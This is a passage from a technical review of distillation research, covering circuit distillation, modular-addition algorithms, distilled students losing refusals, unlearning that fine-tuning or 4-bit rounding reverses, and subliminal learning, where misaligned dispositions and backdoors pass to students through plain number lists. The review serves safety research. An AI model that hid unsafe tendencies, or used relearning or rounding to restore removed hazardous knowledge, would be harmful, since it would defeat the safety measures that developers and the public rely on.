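If ordinary distillation doesn't determine which procedure the student learns, an obvious remedy is to add a loss term that penalizes differences from the teacher's procedure. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) did this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and versions with one and three billion parameters as students. The two tasks were to track which object is in which box and to infer what a character in a story believes, for example about a book that somebody moved while she was out of the room.

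They started from circuits that interpretability research had already described. For each relevant head in the student, they looked for a teacher head whose removal had a similar effect on performance. The student then trained on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\,(1-\mathrm{CKA}_c)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the teacher's answers, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and the sum covers the matched pairs of heads. CKA (centred kernel alignment) is 1 when two heads treat the same inputs as similar to one another, even if the heads have different sizes.

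On the box task, the larger student began with an accuracy of 0.72. Ordinary distillation of the whole model raised it to 0.78 and circuit distillation raised it to 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the teacher. On the beliefs task, the student began at 0.58 and reached 0.63 with ordinary distillation and 0.65 with circuit distillation, compared with 0.76 for the teacher. Circuit distillation changed only 11% to 15% of the student's heads. The results depended heavily on how heads were paired. With random pairing, accuracy fell to 0.63 on the box task and 0.49 on the beliefs task, below the student's starting accuracy on both.

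Wadhwa and colleagues tested the smaller student on new box prompts to see whether it had acquired the teacher's mechanism, which higher accuracy alone doesn't prove. The average CKA of the matched heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on the answers alone. This is weak evidence, since the training maximised CKA. Stronger evidence is that three key heads came to put 56% of their attention on the correct object, up from 37%, although the loss didn't include an attention term. The causal importance of the student's heads also became more like that of their paired teacher heads, with the rank correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after ordinary training.

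With a correlation of 0.55, the student is far from a copy of the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues also point out that the method needs access to the teacher's internals, a circuit that researchers have already identified, and a student that can already do the task a little. The method transfers mechanisms that researchers understand, so it can't yet preserve ones they haven't found.

### One algorithm or two

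These comparisons work only if researchers can tell when two networks follow the same procedure. That is hard even for modular addition, one of the best-understood tasks in interpretability. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by $p$, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with $p = 59$. The networks place each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$. According to Zhong and colleagues, they then do one of two things:

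- In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. This requires it to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.
- In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on $a+b$, so the network can find the answer from the "slice" it is in. The logit is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

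The extra factor in Pizza is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre and the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$. One network kept 33% accuracy with a single circle and 91% with three.

The factor also reveals which algorithm a network uses, because a Pizza network should be more confident when $a$ and $b$ are close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues scored networks from 0 to 1 on how independent their confidence is of that distance. A network with fixed, uniform attention scored 0.17, as expected for Pizza, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85, as expected for Clock. They concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn different algorithms for the same task.

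McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem. For instance, a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 59 can't be split in this way, but they argue that the networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are neighbours on its own version of the circle, and the right answer is the number that the groups share. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

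At a coarse enough level, all networks that add correctly are the same, but the shared description is specific enough to make predictions. It implies that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for networks of both kinds.

Some of the same researchers later argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the networks don't differ even at the finer level. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined all the neurons for a given circle together. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in a flat disc, the shape that Pizza predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory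 but "does not occur naturally in practice".

That conclusion hasn't settled the matter. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as running the Clock. And if the two kinds of network share the disc, we still need to explain why their confidence depends so differently on the distance between $a$ and $b$.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares the procedures that networks use without first describing them. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether one network's activations resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. To test the method, they programmed networks to detect, in six different ways, whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Four of the ways sort the list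 and two count its elements. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting methods. Two sorting methods are therefore partly the same procedure, and whether they count as one or two depends on how finely one distinguishes procedures. Sun and Toneva define "same algorithm" relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because defining it without one had absurd consequences.

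Finer-grained differences between networks can matter even when the algorithm is the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the relevant layer on modular addition. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of 154 neurons, and a modified training rule spread it over the equivalent of 254. Their checks found the same circle-based algorithm in both, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%. The spread-out networks were more robust to losing neurons, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

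### Refusals, honesty and robustness

For safety, the practical worry is that a student keeps the teacher's skills and loses its restraint. Budathoki and colleagues distilled three small chat models from larger ones on 15,000 harmless instructions, and then measured how often the students complied with harmful requests. They formatted the training text either plainly or with the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. All the tests used the chat template. The largest increases were these:

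| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% |

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, no student's rate rose by more than six percentage points. The comparison is also with the student before distillation rather than with the teacher, so it shows that a student can lose refusals it already had, but not how closely its refusals match the teacher's.

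Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's template, but their figures for Llama and Gemma don't fit that explanation well. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18% when only the student used the chat format, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did. Llama's rate on HarmBench likewise stayed between 11% and 13% when the formats differed and rose sharply when they matched.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, audited models trained to reason step by step. In one comparison, the safety score was 80% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 20% for versions distilled from stronger reasoning models. Here too, the distilled models weren't compared with their teachers, so some of the drop may be faithful copying if the teachers would have complied with the same requests.

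There is less evidence on honesty. The closest measure in the audit is how often a model declines to answer questions about events after its training data ends. Models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, which resembles training on a teacher's text, declined 77% of these questions. But they also declined 74% of questions about 2023, which their training data could have covered, so they had become more likely to decline questions in general, not better at declining the ones they couldn't answer.

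Haskins and Adams cite Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), who found that distilled models often matched their teachers on familiar data but did worse on shifted or corrupted inputs. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that standard distillation tends to make students rely on spurious cues instead of the teacher's reasoning. This second finding is the clearest case of a student doing worse because its mechanism differs from its teacher's, though the training data also played a part, since a cue can replace the teacher's reasoning only if it works on that data.

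For refusals, missing data is the simpler explanation. The harmless instructions gave the students no practice at refusing, and training on other material can weaken a learned behaviour. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because the same instructions weakened refusals far more in one format than in another. Budathoki and colleagues also found that distillation in the chat format shifted the students' internal representation of refusal and made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart inside the network. This finding doesn't settle which explanation is right, because any lasting change in behaviour requires some change inside the network, whatever the cause.

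Gaps in what a student copies can also be useful. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes an on-policy method whose teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student became safer without becoming overcautious. For similar reasons, some researchers hope that if a model is distilled after it has "unlearned" a dangerous ability, the student won't inherit what remains of that ability. But *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that traits can pass to a student through data unrelated to them, so leaving a trait out of the training text doesn't guarantee that the student won't acquire it.

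A cleaner test of the two explanations would be to distil the same student twice, once on harmless requests alone and once with harmful requests and the teacher's refusals added. If the second student refused as reliably as the teacher, even on kinds of attack that were not in its training data, missing data would explain most of the loss. If it refused only the familiar kinds, it would more likely have learned a narrower rule than the teacher's.

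## Models with the same outputs that respond differently to further training

The comparisons so far assume that both networks have finished training. Two models with the same outputs may respond very differently to further training, and the clearest evidence comes from attempts to make a model forget something.

### Unlearning and latent capabilities

A company may find that its language model can recite a copyrighted book or explain how to culture a dangerous virus. The surest remedy is to delete the text from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this is far too expensive for large models. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by training the existing model a little further. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the selected examples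 and otherwise performs as before.

Most methods use a "retain set" of text on which the model should stay as it was and a "forget set" on which it should change. They differ mainly in what they do with the forget set:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the correct next word less likely.
- Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible words.
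- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations in some layers towards a random direction.

Models often seem to forget when judged by their outputs, but they may still have a latent capability, an ability that doesn't show in the outputs and returns after a little further training. Researchers look for one with a "relearning attack", in which they fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten material and see how fast the ability returns.

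Training on the forgotten text would teach it to any model, so relearning that text doesn't show that the model had retained it. Deeb and Roger (2024) had models unlearn a collection of facts, retrained them on some of the facts and tested them on the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods. If the facts used for retraining give no clue to the facts tested, the model must have had the tested facts in its weights all along.

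Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested several on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Nearly all of the lost performance returned after 200 steps of further training. For the older methods in the comparison, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore it.

Hidden knowledge can also be detected more directly. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested whether the middle layers of an unlearned model favoured the right answer to a question over a randomly chosen wrong one. A model with no knowledge of the answer would favour the right one half the time. After one common unlearning method, some layers did so only about 20% of the time, which is too far below chance to happen without some information about which answer is right.

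### The oracle-matching experiment

These methods may fail because they train models toward the wrong outputs. MaxEnt trains a model to give every word the same probability on text it is meant to unlearn, but a model that has never seen Korean doesn't do this when given a Korean sentence. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by giving unlearning an ideal target, the outputs of a model that never learned the unwanted skill, which they call the oracle.

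In the language experiment, the unwanted skill was Korean. All four networks had the same design, with 100 million parameters:

| Network | Starting weights | Training | Relearning of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Random | A billion tokens each of English and Korean | (already learned) |
| Oracle | Random | A billion tokens of English | Slow |
| Tuned reference model | The reference model's | To match the oracle's outputs on English and Korean text | Fast |
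| Fresh student | Random | To match the oracle's outputs on the same text | Slow |

The second experiment tested networks with 300 million parameters on simple arithmetic. The reference model learned all four operations, while the oracle was trained on addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division. In both experiments, the tuned reference model and the fresh student were trained on the oracle's probabilities with the usual distillation loss, which fell almost to zero. The three networks then gave practically the same outputs on this text.

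Lee and colleagues next trained all three models on the unwanted skill for 500 steps. In the language experiment, this used about eight million Korean tokens, less than 1% of the reference model's original training data. They repeated the training at ten learning rates (step sizes) and, at each point, counted the rate that had restored the most skill. The tuned reference model regained the skill much faster than the fresh student in both experiments and at every learning rate. They report this gap as learning curves, not as a single ratio. The fresh student learned the skill at nearly the same speed as the oracle.

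The fresh student relearned Korean slowly, even though its outputs, like the tuned model's, matched the oracle's only approximately. This is evidence against the idea that the tuned model relearned faster because traces of Korean survived in its remaining differences from the oracle. The obvious difference between the tuned model and the fresh student is the weights they started from.

The networks are tiny by current standards, and Korean made up half of the reference model's training text. A dangerous skill would usually make up a far smaller share, so the size of the gap may be different in real cases. The experiment still rules out the idea that unlearning fails only because it lacks a good enough target.

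### Why starting weights matter

Training doesn't act on a network's outputs directly. It changes the weights, and the effect of each change depends on the other weights. A network with two weights is enough to show this. Let

$$f(x) = a\,b\,x,$$

where $a$ determines how strongly the network detects some feature of the input and $b$ determines how much that feature affects the output. The skill is to return the input unchanged, which requires $ab = 1$.

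Suppose a trained network has $a = 3$ and $b = 1/3$, and unlearning sets $b$ to zero. A second network never learned the skill and has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$. Both networks now return zero for every input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

Now train both on the single example $x = 1$, with a correct output of 1. The loss and its slopes are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a.$$

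The loss is 0.5 for both networks, but the slope with respect to $b$ is −3 for the first and −0.1 for the second. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the slope times a learning rate, here 0.1:

| Starting weights | Output for $x=1$ before training | After one step | Steps to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=3,\ b=0$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| $a=0.1,\ b=0$ | 0 | 0.001 | 42 |
| $a=0,\ b=0$ | 0 | 0 | never |

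The first network still has its detector, so training only has to reconnect it, whereas training has to build one in the second. In the third, both slopes are zero, so training can't change anything. The third network is a small version of the untrainable networks that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

Lee gives much the same explanation for real networks in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning mostly leaves the structure behind a skill in place, so the easiest path for further training is to reconnect it. Lee thinks each weight in a large network supports many behaviours, so removing one skill properly means rebuilding much of the network. Lee therefore suspects that an ordinary trained network can't be made to unlearn a skill robustly without a lot of compute.

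*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a random or destructive change can move a model's weights far from their original values without making it forget anything in particular. Across several methods and models, resistance to relearning depended less reliably on how far the weights moved than on whether the changes were concentrated in the weights that matter for the forgotten material and spared those that matter for the rest. In the two-weight network, the change that matters is a reduction in $a$.

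*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) also gives some evidence against Lee's pessimism. It reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually reversed forgetting that happened after the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but earlier forgetting survived. If this holds for stronger attacks and other models, careful unlearning can remove some knowledge, and the usual methods fail partly because they are not careful enough.

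### Adding noise before distilling

The results for the fresh student in the oracle experiment suggest that a developer can suppress an unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the unlearned model into a student network with random starting weights. When Lee and colleagues did this, the students relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

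The student was less resistant to relearning when unlearning had worked poorly on its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while MaxEnt left it with 80% and 1.3%. The student of the RMU teacher was less resistant than the student of the MaxEnt teacher, although it still resisted relearning more than its own teacher did.

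Distilling into a random network means training a whole model again. To make this cheaper, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, in a method they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network, $\beta$ is the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how far to go from the old weights towards the noise. With $\alpha = 0$, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage, until the student has recovered 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or has been through the training data once.

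More damage gives more protection but takes longer to repair. Lee and colleagues measure the protection as

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where each $P$ is a model's performance on the unwanted skill after the attack. $R$ is 0 if UNDO does no better than plain unlearning and 1 if it does as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data. In the language experiment, $R$ rose roughly in proportion to the computing power spent, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In arithmetic, there was little benefit below $\alpha = 0.55$. The strength of the noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and simply shrinking all the weights could also work.

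At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing power. That saving is modest, and the method's larger advantage may be that it requires labeling only about 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, while perfect filtering requires labeling all of it.

The results were less impressive for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters that Google had trained. Lee and colleagues could afford to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in its original training. This was too little to repair heavy damage, as scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, showed:

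| $\alpha$ | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Lee and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 0.25$, which slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge. But other methods designed to resist relearning offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. The team expects a company with the original data and more computing power to do better, which is plausible but untested in their paper.

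### Rounding the weights

A model can also regain lost knowledge when nobody trains it at all. To save memory, developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to a small number of allowed values. With $N$ bits per weight, a simple scheme is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. For methods that also try to preserve the model's usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After rounding to four bits, this rose to 83%. One model's scores for reproducing the books word for word show the pattern:

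| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning changes the weights very little, so a weight's old and new values often round to the same number. If the largest weight is 200, the allowed values are 25 apart at four bits and about 1.6 apart at eight. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values and unlearning shifts a weight by 1, its rounded value changes in about 4% of cases at four bits and 64% at eight. At four bits, rounding therefore cancels most of the unlearning. In line with this, the model in the table also regained knowledge it was supposed to keep, with its score on related retained material rising from 33.7 to 51.3. According to *QUAIL* (2026), rounding tends to cancel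 unlearning if most weights have moved by less than half the distance between allowed values.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, still find a large effect with the same standard methods. On the news articles, unlearned models retained about 13% of the original's knowledge at full precision and about 54% at four bits. They emphasise the slope $g$ and curvature $H$ of the unlearning loss, which determine how much a small change $\Delta W$ in the weights matters:

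$$\mathcal{L}(W+\Delta W) \approx \mathcal{L}(W) + g^{\top}\Delta W + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W^{\top} H\,\Delta W.$$

Unlearning tends to end at a point where this loss rises steeply in many directions, so a small change to the weights in any of those directions undoes it. Wang and colleagues therefore simulate rounding of the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only some layers. For one unlearning method, this reduced the 4-bit model's score on knowledge it was meant to forget from 50.9 to 33.0, about the same as a model that never saw the articles (33.1). It also reduced the score on knowledge the model was meant to keep from 45.8 to 38.9.

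The trade-off was much harsher in *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026), which tested seven methods on questions about fictional authors. Three never made the model forget. For the other four, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from under 4% to between 5% and 26%, while 8-bit rounding did no harm. Khan and Sohel's own fix kept that accuracy below 5%, but accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to remember also fell below 5%, compared with about 52% for gradient ascent. These results concern adapters, small sets of extra weights that hold everything learned in fine-tuning. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapters into the main model before 4-bit rounding, the forgotten answers didn't come back.

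Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning, but it does not always do so. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effects mostly survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. A developer who tests a model at full precision and then releases a 4-bit version has to repeat the tests on that version, because its weights are different.

### Frozen models and fresh copies

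Tests of behaviour can still be very useful for a model whose weights never change. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove a simple bound on how likely a model is to reproduce a passage. For example, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of at most 0.5 at 90 of the 100 tokens in a passage, given the true text up to that point, then it reproduces the whole passage with a probability of at most $0.5^{90}$, or about $10^{-27}$. That may be all a publisher needs from a company that runs the model on its own servers and doesn't modify it. But the bound gives no information about how many steps of training would bring the passage back.

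A behavioural match therefore establishes what a frozen model does on the inputs it covers, but not how the model will behave after further training. How much this matters depends on who controls the weights. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers can reapply the unlearning afterwards, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that this would take little compute. Once the weights are public, nobody can force users to reapply the unlearning after they fine-tune the model.

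A copy that matches the original more closely inside is not always safer. If the original has a dangerous latent capability, a copy of its weights has the same capability, but a fresh student trained only on its outputs may not. This depends on the teacher's outputs revealing little of the capability, as the weaker results with RMU suggest. Training on outputs alone can also lose refusals that developers want to keep.

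In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee extends the idea to a model that behaves safely while hiding unsafe tendencies. Lee argues that a fresh student would be more likely to learn the teacher's safe behavior than its hidden tendencies. Lee calls the explanation of why this might work speculative, and the experiments tested skills such as Korean and multiplication, which the teacher had no reason to hide.

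## Traits that pass from teacher to student without appearing in the data

Distilling a model into a fresh student removes a hidden tendency only if the model's outputs don't carry it. Sometimes they do, even when they are only lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They called it subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from training data that doesn't mention or express the trait.

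### Learning a preference from numbers

The standard experiment runs as follows:

1. Researchers give a language model a trait, for instance with the hidden instruction "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
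4. They fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Then they ask it to name its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used different methods to train two students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. One student named the cat 87% of the time, and the other did so 3% of the time.

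The trait can also be harmful. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with a misaligned disposition. Its student trained only on number sequences, but 29.55% of the student's valid answers were misaligned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found similar effects when the data were computer code, solutions to maths problems or the symbols of chemical elements. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students can also pick up backdoors and abilities, such as predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights.

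### Why the same starting weights help

There is a short argument for why a student that starts from the teacher's original weights should drift towards the teacher, whatever the training data are about. Let the student's weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is the shift that gave the teacher its trait. If $d$ is small, then on any input $x$ the two networks' outputs differ by roughly

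$$f_T(x) - f_S(x) \approx J(x)\,d,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Suppose the student trains to reduce the squared difference $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\|f_S - f_T\|^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves its weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top (f_T - f_S)\big] \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top J\big]\,d.$$

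The inner product of this movement with the teacher's shift is

$$d^\top \Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J d\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The inner product can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's shift doesn't change its outputs on any training input. When it is positive, the two movements point at least partly the same way. Language models train on probabilities instead of squared differences, which puts an extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but this can't make the result negative either. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* as covering a single, sufficiently small step on any output of the teacher.

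A network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how much this establishes. Its number output is $u + 0.1v$, and its liking for owls is $v$. The student starts with both weights at zero, and the teacher has $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, so the teacher's number output is 0.1. Training the student to match only this output, for one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, moves it to $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.01$. The student has acquired a hundredth of the teacher's liking for owls from data unrelated to owls.

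But the argument concerns only the weights. If the liking for owls were $v - u$, the teacher's would still be 1, while the same step would take the student's to −0.09. The student's liking for owls would fall even though its weights had moved closer to the teacher's. The argument also gives no lower limit on the size of the effect, and it doesn't cover long training with large steps, during which $J$ changes and the student may find some other way to fit the data. If the student starts from different weights, the theorem has no bearing on whether a trait will pass, because the two networks' outputs differ for many reasons besides the trait, and $d$ needn't have any useful meaning among the student's weights.

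The theorem also does not directly cover most of the experiments. A teacher that differs from the student only in having a hidden instruction has the same weights, so $d$ is zero. The argument applies only if the instruction acts much like a small change in the weights.

Liu and colleagues extend the reasoning to many training steps. They define the "preference gap" of a reply as how much more probable it is under the trait-inducing instruction than under neutral ones, on a logarithmic scale. The teacher's own replies have a positive gap on average. Each training step moves the student toward the trait by an amount proportional to the gap, plus a remainder that can be positive or negative. The trait grows if the accumulated gaps outweigh the accumulated remainders, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't show that the remainders stay small. In their measurements, the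 gap of a single example correlated only weakly with its immediate effect (0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the correlation between gap and drift toward the trait after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of that increase is expected, because averaging over a group removes noise.

### What carries the trait

Researchers have looked in different places for the signal behind subliminal learning. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that a model that becomes more likely to write "owl" also becomes more likely to write, say, "087". Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still passed when the training data contained no entangled tokens. They traced the effect to a few "divergence tokens", the positions at which teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues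 (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that leaving these positions out of training eliminated the effect.

The signal may be even simpler in some models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those counts, which removed any dependence on the prompt or on neighbouring numbers. In three versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models, these artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer. It mattered which numbers were frequent, since transfer fell almost to nothing in five of six comparisons when the researchers reassigned the frequencies to other numbers.

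In four models from another open family, OLMo, the artificial lists kept only 5–36% of the effect. Cloud et al. and Schrodi et al. had also lost most of the effect when they shuffled numbers between replies in larger models. The figures for Pythia may be high partly because its teachers wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per list on average, so order could hardly matter. With twelve Pythia teachers that wrote longer lists, frequencies alone kept 11% of the effect.

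Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked inside the networks instead. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues computed one for each trait as the average difference between the model's activations with the trait-inducing instruction and with a neutral one. Their main tests were interventions:

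- They removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction. Students of this teacher acquired almost nothing.
- They added the vector to a model without the instruction. The numbers it wrote did pass on the trait.
- They computed the corresponding vector in a trained student and undid the student's shift along it. This removed more than half of the trait.

Adding a fixed vector to the activations is equivalent to changing a network's biases, so these results partly close the gap between the theorem and the experiments with instructed teachers. They also help explain why some traits don't pass. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the model's stated favourite animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

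Zhao and Zhong compared several of these explanations. For 30 traits at a time, they measured how much each teacher's data raised the probability of each of the 30 answers, then tried to predict those changes. Predictions from steering had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the actual changes. A score that combined entangled tokens with the teacher's changes in token frequencies had correlations of −0.04 to 0.29.

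Tang and colleagues are more doubtful about steering as a predictor. Among 102 Pythia teachers that preferred dogs, those whose vectors steered well also tended to pass on the trait, but this association vanished once the researchers controlled for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs. A successful prediction from steering is therefore weaker evidence for the mechanism than it seems, though this doesn't refute Blank and colleagues, who compared different traits in larger models.

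These accounts are mostly compatible. Divergence tokens and number frequencies are features of the data, and a steering vector is a change that the data cause in the student. That change may also depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, always using the model's default system prompt. The student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with that prompt but 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. In similar students, applying the learned changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. An audit of such a student under another prompt could easily miss the trait.

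### The dispute over low-rank training and optimisers

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by leaving the original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learning a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which it can act. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction has 65,536.

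Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and absent under full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning. They argued that transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. They thought that with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a few weights with very large gradients drown out the trait's faint signal. Nief and colleagues disagreed, because they had obtained transfer with SGD.

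Feng and colleagues seem to have resolved most of this. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, although the lowest ranks need a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 10,000 lists, only the lowest ranks acquired the trait, but with 500,000, every rank did, and so did full fine-tuning. Training on the same 10,000 lists 40 times worked poorly compared with training on new ones. With SGD, the trait transferred when the model trained on 100,000 different lists, but not when it trained on 10,000 repeated for the same number of steps.

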